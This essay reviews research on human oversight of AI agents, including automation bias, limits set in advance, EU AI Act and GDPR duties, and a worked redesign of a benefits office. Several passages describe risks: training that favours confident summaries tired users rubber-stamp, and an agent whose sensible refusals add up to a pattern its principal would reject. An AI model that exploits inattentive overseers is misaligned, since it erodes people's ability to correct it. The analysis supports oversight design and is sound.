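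Mitchell and colleagues also argue that developers make the problem worse by measuring success mainly by speed, accuracy and throughput. They describe a possible feedback loop in which a tired user approves a confident summary that is easy to skim, the developer counts the approval as a success, and training then favours more such summaries. Each link is plausible, but they present the loop as a risk and don't claim that anyone has observed it.

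### The replies to the argument

Mitchell and colleagues dispute the expectation that users will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that a person is supposed to authorise, and that agents are improving too quickly for people to keep up. Experienced users interrupt agents more often, which is some evidence of adaptation, but the interruption rate doesn't show whether they interrupt at the right moments.

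Another view is that better explanations and activity logs will solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree but warn that explanations can be wrong or increase misplaced trust, and that no interface makes up for a long shift or a user's lack of skill. Better tools may still help a good deal. Wu and colleagues found that developers who inspected a line-by-line record of changes were less likely to approve four risky types of action without close review. They suggest that the record gives people something concrete to check.

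A more radical objection is that oversight will become unnecessary as developers get better at making AI systems act as people intend. Mitchell and colleagues reply that this assumes advances nobody has yet demonstrated, and that training on people's approval works only if those people are paying attention. They add that current rules require oversight, but this is their weakest point, since a law can require something that doesn't work.

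### What developers and deployers could change

Mitchell and colleagues want developers to add deliberate friction. For example, the software could prompt caseworkers to record their own view of a claim before it shows the agent's recommendation, or to state the assumption behind an approval. To keep caseworkers from clicking through these prompts without thinking, developers would also reduce the number of requests. The agent would work within fixed limits and submit finished work for review, and automated checks would cover anything that doesn't need human judgement. Users seem to want something similar. In the *Hedwig* survey, 11 of the 21 respondents preferred check-ins at key milestones, and another two wanted them only when something risky or unexpected happened.

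The software could also monitor the overseer. If a caseworker's review times fall while the approval rate stays the same, the caseworker may have stopped reading. Planted errors would give more direct evidence, and a caseworker who missed one could be given a break, a different task or retraining. Spain's AI agency would confine such errors to test environments for safety, but Anthropic's experiment suggests a way to use them in live work, because it changed only the text that testers saw and approving the dangerous command ran nothing dangerous.

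Organisations that deploy agents would be responsible for overseers' working conditions. Mitchell and colleagues recommend enforced breaks, rotation between tasks, and shifts that divide long or high-stakes work among several people. They also want overseers to practise the underlying task regularly without AI. If each caseworker decided claims by hand for one day a fortnight, the office would lose a tenth of its reviewing time but keep people who could take over if it had to stop the agent. The office should also drop productivity targets that discourage scrutiny, and should not let anyone approve work if they benefit from the approval.

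Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that these supports have drawbacks. Monitoring overseers is workplace surveillance, and a manager could use the results in performance reviews. People also adjust their behaviour to suit whatever is measured. A caseworker who knows the office tracks review times can leave each request open for two minutes while reading the news. Users may also dislike systems that make them think harder. Mitchell and colleagues base their case for these measures on research into other kinds of automation and don't test them on people who supervise agents.

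### Limits set in advance

If an agent asks for approval less often, more depends on the limits that someone has set beforehand. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, develop this idea into a full account of anticipatory oversight, in which a person sets an agent's limits before it acts and revises them after inspecting what it did. They call the limits and instructions a "normative agenda", which typically has four kinds of content:

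- **Purposes:** what the agent should achieve. At the benefits office, this might be to complete the evidence for each claim.
- **Authorisation boundaries:** what the agent may and may not do. It might request wage records but never refuse a claim.
- **Considerations:** values and commitments that guide cases the rules don't settle, such as patience with applicants who are ill.
- **Escalation triggers:** conditions for handing control to a person, for instance when an employer contradicts an applicant.

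The main example is an agent that manages a research leader's correspondence. It declines meetings for sensible reasons, such as a slot that is already taken. Over a week, however, most of the people it turns away are students, because students tend to ask at short notice. The leader considers supervising students a central duty and would object to the pattern, but might have approved every refusal. A person who approves actions one at a time can therefore miss a fault even while paying perfect attention.

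Once the leader notices the pattern, a new rule can protect next week's students, but the first group has already been turned away. Baum and colleagues identify four points at which the method can fail: specifying the agenda, translating it for the agent, the agent's compliance with it, and inspecting the results. Inspection may be the hardest at scale. A supervisor reading a log of 20,000 actions will get as tired as a caseworker approving them, so the office would need good samples and summaries. Baum and colleagues also discuss the risk that setting an agenda creates an illusion of control.

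On one view, whoever sets an AI agent's agenda must answer for what the agent does, even if they are not at fault, because they could have taken precautions. At a benefits office, for example, this would usually be the manager who set the agent's limits, not the caseworker on duty.

### When an agent falls under Article 14

Most of the evidence on how people supervise agents comes from coding agents, but Article 14 generally doesn't apply to them. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) explains that "agent" is not a legal category in the AI Act, which regulates AI systems largely according to their use. An agent is high-risk if it screens job applications or assesses people's creditworthiness, but not if it processes invoices, and usually not if it writes and tests software. The paper reported in April 2026 that the Commission's AI Office had published no guidance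 specifically on agents.

The European Commission's draft guidelines also start from whether the system's use is on the Act's high-risk list. The benefits agent falls under Article 14 because it helps assess people's eligibility for public benefits. Splitting its work among several smaller agents probably wouldn't change this. According to Secure Privacy, a compliance vendor, the draft treats agentic components that jointly influence a high-risk decision as one system.

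The vendor also warns that an organisation becomes the provider if it repurposes a general-purpose system for a use on the high-risk list. For example, if an official told an AI assistant bought for writing emails to assess claims, the office could become legally responsible for designing the system so that people can oversee and stop it, even though the office did not build it.

### Whether advance limits satisfy the law

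The benefits office could comply with Article 14 without 20,000 clicks a day, but its overseers would still need to be able to intervene, override the agent and stop it. Limits set in advance don't provide these abilities by themselves. Baum and Laux point out that such limits shape the process that produces decisions but can't change a particular decision.

Baum and colleagues describe anticipatory oversight as "arguably in line with" Article 14 and present it as a complement to intervention. The escalation triggers determine when a person steps in. This combination has a good chance of satisfying the law. The Act requires oversight measures to match a system's autonomy and allows providers to build them in, and a manager who revises the limits every week is overseeing the agent during its period of use. If the office relied on limits alone and had no way to halt the agent or reverse a refusal,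 it would probably not comply. The draft European standard has a clause on cases where real-time intervention is infeasible, which may eventually clarify how far limits set in advance can replace intervention.

Stopping an agent is also harder than switching off a scoring model, because the agent may be halfway through a task. If it has cancelled an applicant's old payment but not yet set up the new one, stopping it leaves the applicant with neither. The Act expects a system to halt in a safe state, so the provider would have to ensure the agent completes or undoes such paired steps. Correcting an agent midway may not work well either. One developer told Dhanorkar and colleagues that a redirected agent "doesn't get back on track", so the developer had to stop it, rewrite the instructions and start again. A benefits office can't start again if the agent has already sent refusal letters.

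Setting an agent's limits in advance also wouldn't take the office's decisions outside Article 22 of the GDPR. A manager who only sets those limits takes no part in individual refusals, so a refusal would probably still be solely automated if no caseworker took part in it either.

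## Why oversight needs technical, social, legal and ethical design together

A benefits office whose oversight works badly could buy a clearer screen, hire another caseworker or write a stricter rule. The case for changing such things together has four premises:

1. Oversight works only if the overseer has the power to intervene, understands the situation, has self-control and has intentions that fit the job.
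2. These conditions depend on different things: the interface, staffing and training, legal duties, and a choice of what to protect.
3. Improving one of these things can undo another.
4. Usually no single organisation controls them all.

If the premises are true, the organisations involved need to design the parts together, or at least find out how they work in combination.

### The four conditions

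In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) assume that oversight mainly aims to reduce risk, and ask what a person needs in order to do that. They define an overseer as effective if and only if the person meets four conditions.

*Causal power* is the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. A stop button might be enough for a factory robot, but one that doesn't work is only a "pseudo-option". A caseworker lacks only causal power if they read the seasonal worker's letter, see that the refusal is wrong and mark it for correction, but the mark goes to a queue that nobody reads.

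*Epistemic access* means knowing enough about the situation, including what the risk is and which action would reduce it. A caseworker who had an hour per claim, full authority and a strong desire to help would still refuse the seasonal worker's claim if the post room scanned letters into a different system without telling anyone.

*Self-control* is the ability to choose a course of action and follow it through. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a person overseeing self-driving vehicles, a job so dull that a normal person's mind wanders. At the benefits office, a caseworker might know that a refusal is wrong and intend to correct it before the letters go out at six, but fall asleep first.

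*Fitting intentions* means wanting to reduce the risk while giving suitable weight to other people's interests. A racist who oversees university admissions could override a ranking to keep people of colour out. A more ordinary case is a caseworker who knows the seasonal worker's claim is valid and could approve it, but signs the refusal anyway to protect a bonus for closing claims quickly.

On this account, anyone who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible for reducing the risk, so an effective overseer is a morally responsible person with fitting intentions.

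Sterz and colleagues analysed a concept but did not test it on working overseers. They treat effectiveness as a matter of degree and leave open how much is enough, so their conditions are better for finding out what an office lacks than for deciding whether it passes. Of these conditions, the AI Act covers power and understanding fairly well but has little that directly corresponds to fitting intentions.

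### What the conditions depend on

Chiodo and colleagues sort the failures of human-in-the-loop arrangements into five groups, which also show how many parts of an organisation can cause trouble:

- **Machine:** unexpected inputs, or biased and wrong outputs. The benefits model cannot read letters.
- **Process and workflow:** too little time, power or support. The caseworkers have 76 seconds per claim.
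- **Interface:** incomplete outputs, confusing screens or insufficient training. The score is on one screen and the evidence on five others.
- **Human:** fatigue, automation bias or a lack of courage. A caseworker doubts a score but doesn't want an argument.
- **Outside circumstances:** unreasonable laws, political pressure or a lack of resources. A minister promises a decision on every claim within a day.

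The groups come mainly from Chiodo and colleagues' consultations with startups, whose staff understood technical failures well but understood the other four groups less consistently. The list does not show how often each kind of failure occurs.

The fire at Notre-Dame Cathedral in April 2019 involved most of these groups, although the alarm was a fairly simple system. It detected the fire and sent the message "fire" to the monitoring office, but didn't give the exact location. French alarms never call the fire brigade automatically, to avoid false callouts, so a person had to confirm the fire first. The employee on duty was on his third day in the job and had no supervisor. He sent a guard to check the attic, a six-minute climb, but the guard went to the attic of the sacristy next door. The employee then called his manager instead of the fire brigade and couldn't reach him. More than 30 minutes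 passed between the first detection and the call to the brigade.

The case is good evidence that failures have several sources, but it doesn't show as clearly that only a joint redesign would have helped. If the message had named the right attic, the guard might have found the fire in six minutes, despite the poor training and the rule on callouts. Sometimes one repair is enough, and an easy one is worth making before starting a larger project.

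The four conditions do not match the parts of an organisation one to one. Sterz and colleagues expect training to help with all of them. Time pressure can reduce understanding and, in extreme cases, remove the power to act, when the option to override disappears before anyone can use it. A manager who wants caseworkers to understand claims better may therefore have to reduce their caseload as well as change the interface.

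### Overseeing one scan and a thousand scans

Gaube and colleagues offer a framework for describing all these parts in one document. It has a task layer, where people and an AI system do the work, and an oversight layer, where people monitor that work and intervene. Each layer includes a task, technology, people and an organisation. Either layer may work without one of these. For example, the task layer might have no human operator, and the overseers might have no special software.

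Their main example is an AI tool that looks for bleeding in CT scans of the head. In the task layer, the tool highlights suspicious areas and gives a probability of bleeding, and a radiologist interprets the scan. The hospital's protocols and computer systems also belong to this layer. The oversight layer has three parts:

- **Real-time oversight** concerns the individual patient. The radiologist notices that the tool has missed a bleed and corrects the report.
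- **Systemic oversight** concerns patterns across patients. Senior radiologists and safety staff look at alert rates, groups of overrides and changes after software updates. They can have the model retrained, restrict it to certain patients or suspend it.
- **Compliance oversight** concerns legal and contractual duties. Compliance officers and regulators can order retraining or withdraw the tool's approval.

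In each part, people monitor, assess the risk, decide and intervene, then monitor the effects. They also need to pass information between the parts. For example, the tool may perform poorly on patients who have recently had surgery. A radiologist who corrects two such scans in a month might not think them important, but a safety team that sees every override could notice the pattern and stop the tool's use on those patients. The team can only do this if the radiologists' software records overrides.

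A caseworker at the benefits office could correct the seasonal worker's claim, a supervisor could notice that the model refuses most seasonal workers, and an authority could order the provider to fix the model.

Gaube and colleagues applied a template based on the framework to hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. Members of the team filled it in themselves, and they report that it exposed dependencies and risks they might otherwise have missed. They did not measure whether organisations that complete the template harm fewer people.

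### The overseer's job

Overseers also need to know what their task is. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes four workshops in which 12 psychologists and computer scientists with grading experience were asked to oversee an AI system that had graded student tests. Participants had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or about 15 seconds each. Most began by regrading every answer themselves, which they found inefficient and frustrating, and several felt useless or bored.

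The participants then thought of ways to check only some of the answers, but their aims differed. Some looked for points the AI had awarded unfairly, others for students it had wrongly failed. One participant concentrated on tests with full marks because this seemed efficient, then felt bad about lowering people's grades. Another argued that getting too many points doesn't hurt a student. Two caseworkers who aren't told the purpose of their checks could differ in the same way, with one looking for fraud and the other for wrongful refusals.

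Participants wanted to understand their role and the AI, to contribute something meaningful, and to have contact with other people. Faas and colleagues combined these wishes with a model of good work from organisational psychology, in which a job should be stimulating, let people master it, give them autonomy, connect them with others and make tolerable demands. They drew up 12 points for designers to consider. One suggestion is a screen with a "change grading" button but no "accept" button, so that overseers don't feel obliged to grade everything again. The workshops produced paper sketches, and nobody tested whether these would help people catch more errors.

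A good screen also can't replace colleagues. Banks (2026), in *Humans-around-the-loop*, argues that the quality of oversight depends on relationships among the professionals who use a system, and on their relationships with its developers and the people affected. An experienced caseworker might tell a new one that a three-month gap is normal for people who work at the local cannery. Banks expects AI to make such conversations rarer, because people have less reason to ask when the system gives a confident output. Banks makes a sociological argument and does not measure oversight, but the argument is plausible for an office where staff spend less than two minutes on a claim.

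### Checks on the overseers

Overseers may be incompetent or have bad incentives, so somebody has to check them too. Laux (2024), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, borrows from the theory of democracy, in which institutions earn trust by assuming that officials may fail. Laux proposes six principles, mainly for public bodies:

- **Justification:** the body explains why it uses the system and supports its plan for oversight with evidence.
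- **Periodical mandates:** auditors rotate, so that they don't depend on one client.
- **Collective decisions:** several people decide, so that one person's bias or bad motive matters less.
- **Limited competence of institutions:** oversight bodies have limited powers and check one another.
- **Justiciability and accountability:** people can appeal or go to court.
- **Transparency:** the public can see how oversight works and how well overseers perform in tests.

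These checks can conflict with each other and with the rest of the work. Rotation makes auditors more independent, but they may leave just as they have learned how the system works. Laux also considers two reviewers too few to gain much from pooling their judgements. If three caseworkers each judge 80% of claims correctly and make independent mistakes, their majority is right about 90% of the time. But giving each of 200 claims three five-minute reviews would take 3,000 minutes, more than twice the time the office has.

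### When one improvement undoes another

A rule meant to make overseers accountable can discourage them from intervening. Sterz and colleagues give the example of overseers who must file a report whenever they override an output. If they doubt they could explain the override well, they may leave a bad output alone. An organization could avoid this by requiring reasons for every decision, but then every decision would take longer.

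The screen without an "accept" button would encourage overseers to concentrate on doubtful cases, which makes sense if their job is to find errors. But the British regulator's draft guidance requires a meaningful review of *every* decision that an organisation wants to treat as not solely automated. A designer who made this change without asking a lawyer could therefore bring most of the office's decisions under the rules on automated decision-making.

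Participants in the grading workshops also wanted the AI to behave like a colleague. One group designed it as a penguin that danced when a student's answer was good. Faas and colleagues warn that a human-like AI may make overseers more biased, even if it makes the job less lonely.

These conflicts are plausible. The legal one follows directly from the draft guidance, but the psychological ones are mostly predictions. An office should test these predictions, since a reporting rule might work well where caseworkers trust their manager.

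Different organisations usually control different parts of oversight. A provider designs the screen, an office employs the caseworkers, a ministry sets the budget and a legislature writes the duties. Having one organisation in charge makes joint design easier but doesn't guarantee it. Uber controlled almost everything about its test car in Tempe except the law, and the oversight still failed.

### Redesigning the benefits office

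Suppose a careful review of a claim takes six minutes. In their 1,260 minutes, the caseworkers can review 210 of the 1,000 claims, and they sign the other 790 unread. A better explanation screen that cut the review to five minutes would raise the number reviewed to 252, still leaving about three-quarters of the claims without a careful review.

Suppose also that the model proposes 200 refusals a day, of which 30 are wrong. The other 20 errors are payments it should have refused. Caseworkers notice 60% of the wrongful refusals they review carefully, but correct only half of those they notice, because their manager dislikes overrides. The table uses hypothetical figures to compare some possible changes.

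| Change | Wrongful refusals corrected per day, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| None | 2 |
| Better screen: five minutes per review, 80% of errors noticed | 3 |
| More authority: caseworkers correct 90% of the errors they notice | 3 |
| Different caseload: caseworkers review only the 200 proposed refusals | 9 |
| All three | 22 |

The three changes would add about 20 corrections if the office made them together, compared with a total of about ten if it made each one separately. A caseworker corrects an error only after opening the file, noticing the problem and acting on it, so the three rates multiply. The office would also have to count new mistakes. If caseworkers wrongly overturned 5% of the 170 correct refusals, they would approve eight or nine claims they should have refused.

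A joint design would go further than these three changes and assign each one to somebody.

| Part | What would change | Who would have to act |
|---|---|---|
| Stated purpose | Preventing wrongful refusals takes priority over finding undeserved payments | The ministry decides and the office publishes the decision |
| Caseload | Caseworkers decide the 200 proposed refusals, about 67 each, and the model approves the rest | The office changes the workflow and the legislature authorises automatic approvals |
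| Interface | Letters and payslips appear beside the claim, and the score appears only after the caseworker records a first view | The provider builds it and caseworkers try it out |
| Authority to depart from the score | Caseworkers can approve a claim without asking a manager, and give reasons for every decision | The head of the office changes the rules and drops targets for speed |
| Appeal route | A different caseworker hears the applicant and considers new evidence | The legislature grants the right, the office staffs it and the provider corrects recurring errors |

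The purpose has to be decided first because it determines which claims the caseworkers read. The choice is ethical and political, and its drawback is that nobody would look for the 20 undeserved payments. A ministry more worried about fraud would need a different design.

The law could also make the plan impossible. If it does not allow automatic approvals, caseworkers would have to take a meaningful part in all 1,000 decisions. At five minutes each, this would require 12 caseworkers.

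Time is tight even with that authority. The 200 reviews take 1,000 minutes, which leaves 260. If writing reasons takes a minute per claim, only 60 minutes remain, enough for three appeals at 20 minutes each. A fourth caseworker would raise the number of appeals to 24. The ministry would learn this only if it planned the appeal route, the duty to give reasons and the staffing together.

### The example of aviation

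Aviation seems to contradict the argument. Separate rules cover aircraft, pilots' training, working hours and air traffic control, and flying is very safe.

The rules are separate, but people connect them in practice. Gaube and colleagues describe air traffic control, where controllers can override the software's recommendations and supervisors can split a busy sector of airspace or merge quiet ones to even out the workload. Changes to a system often have to run in simulations for several weeks without an incident before anyone uses them live. If safety staff find a situation where people can't oversee the system, they tell the controllers, the software's developers and the regulator, who can each make changes.

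The objection therefore shows that oversight doesn't need one rulebook or one design team. Separate rules can work if somebody tests the parts together and reports failures to everyone who can fix them, but the objection doesn't show that a benefits office can do without this testing and reporting. Failures are also easier to notice in aviation, because nobody can overlook a crash. A wrongly refused benefits applicant may give up, and the office would count the claim as closed.

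### Whether anyone could enforce it

A regulator would struggle to fine an office for "insufficient joint design". Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave words such as "sufficient" and "fitting" open because requirements differ between systems, but an inspector needs more definite criteria.

The template by Gaube and colleagues helps a little. An office uses it to state who oversees the system, what they can change, which signals they receive and when they must act, and an inspector can check whether the answers are true. But the office could complete it accurately and still miss 40 of its 50 errors.

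The inspector would learn more from a test with planted errors. If caseworkers take it with their usual screen, at their usual speed and under the usual rules on overriding, it tests the parts together, and the inspector can see that the office has failed without knowing which part is at fault. Laux wants technical standards to require organisations to disclose how well their overseers perform, which would let outsiders compare offices.

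This answers the objection where people agree on what counts as an error. It works less well for fairness, where Laux expects benchmarks to be harder to agree on, and hardly at all for an applicant's dignity. To protect fairness and dignity, a regulator would probably have to enforce specific duties, such as a duty to let applicants speak to the caseworker. So the objection succeeds against a general legal duty to design jointly, but not against using joint design to meet a duty that someone can test.

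### Whether shared duties blur accountability

When several people design oversight together, each can blame the others if it fails. Gaube and colleagues found this risk in their own hiring example, in which software transcribes recorded job interviews and scores the applicants. The software makes more transcription errors when the sound is poor, especially for people whose first language isn't English. A hiring manager checks individual scores, and a technician watches the results for groups. The template showed that each of these two official overseers might assume the other was dealing with the problem, so that neither did.

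Sterz and colleagues reply on philosophical grounds that if two people each had the power, knowledge and self-control to prevent a harm, both are responsible, and neither is less responsible because of the other. This is a good answer to someone making excuses, but they warn against using their account of responsibility as a model for the law.

Naming one person for each part and one for the combined result is a practical way to keep responsibility clear. At the benefits office, the provider's product manager could answer for the screen, and the head of the office could answer for the number of wrongful refusals that get through. Designing the parts separately wouldn't make blame clearer, since the provider could still call a missed error "human error" and the office could call it a software fault.

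It is still hard to identify the cause of a problem when several parts change at once. If the provider introduces a new screen in the same month that the office raises the caseload, nobody will know which change made caseworkers miss more errors. The office could repeat the test after each change, but this takes time and requires the provider to announce its updates. This difficulty is a good reason to assign duties carefully, but it does little to justify keeping the designers apart.

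### Systems that nobody should use

Some systems may be impossible to oversee, however well people design the work around them. If a system acts faster than anyone can respond and its effects are irreversible, a better screen won't give the overseer causal power. Gaube and colleagues accept that oversight is sometimes beyond human ability, and note that scholars have questioned whether overseeing lethal autonomous weapons is ethically defensible.

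Other systems are easy to oversee but still unethical. The benefits office could buy a model that predicts which applicants are too ill to appeal, and use it to refuse their claims first. Alert caseworkers with full authority could check every prediction and correct the errors, but this would make the system more harmful. The conditions that Sterz and colleagues propose could rule this out only if "fitting" intentions meant more than intending to do the assigned job well.

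This objection is right, and it limits the argument. Joint design can show an office how to oversee a system, but it can't give the office a good reason to use one. It also favours going ahead, because people who have spent six months designing screens and appeal routes will be reluctant to return the model. Before that work begins, someone else should decide whether to use the system, and they should be able to reverse the decision if the caseworkers fail the test.
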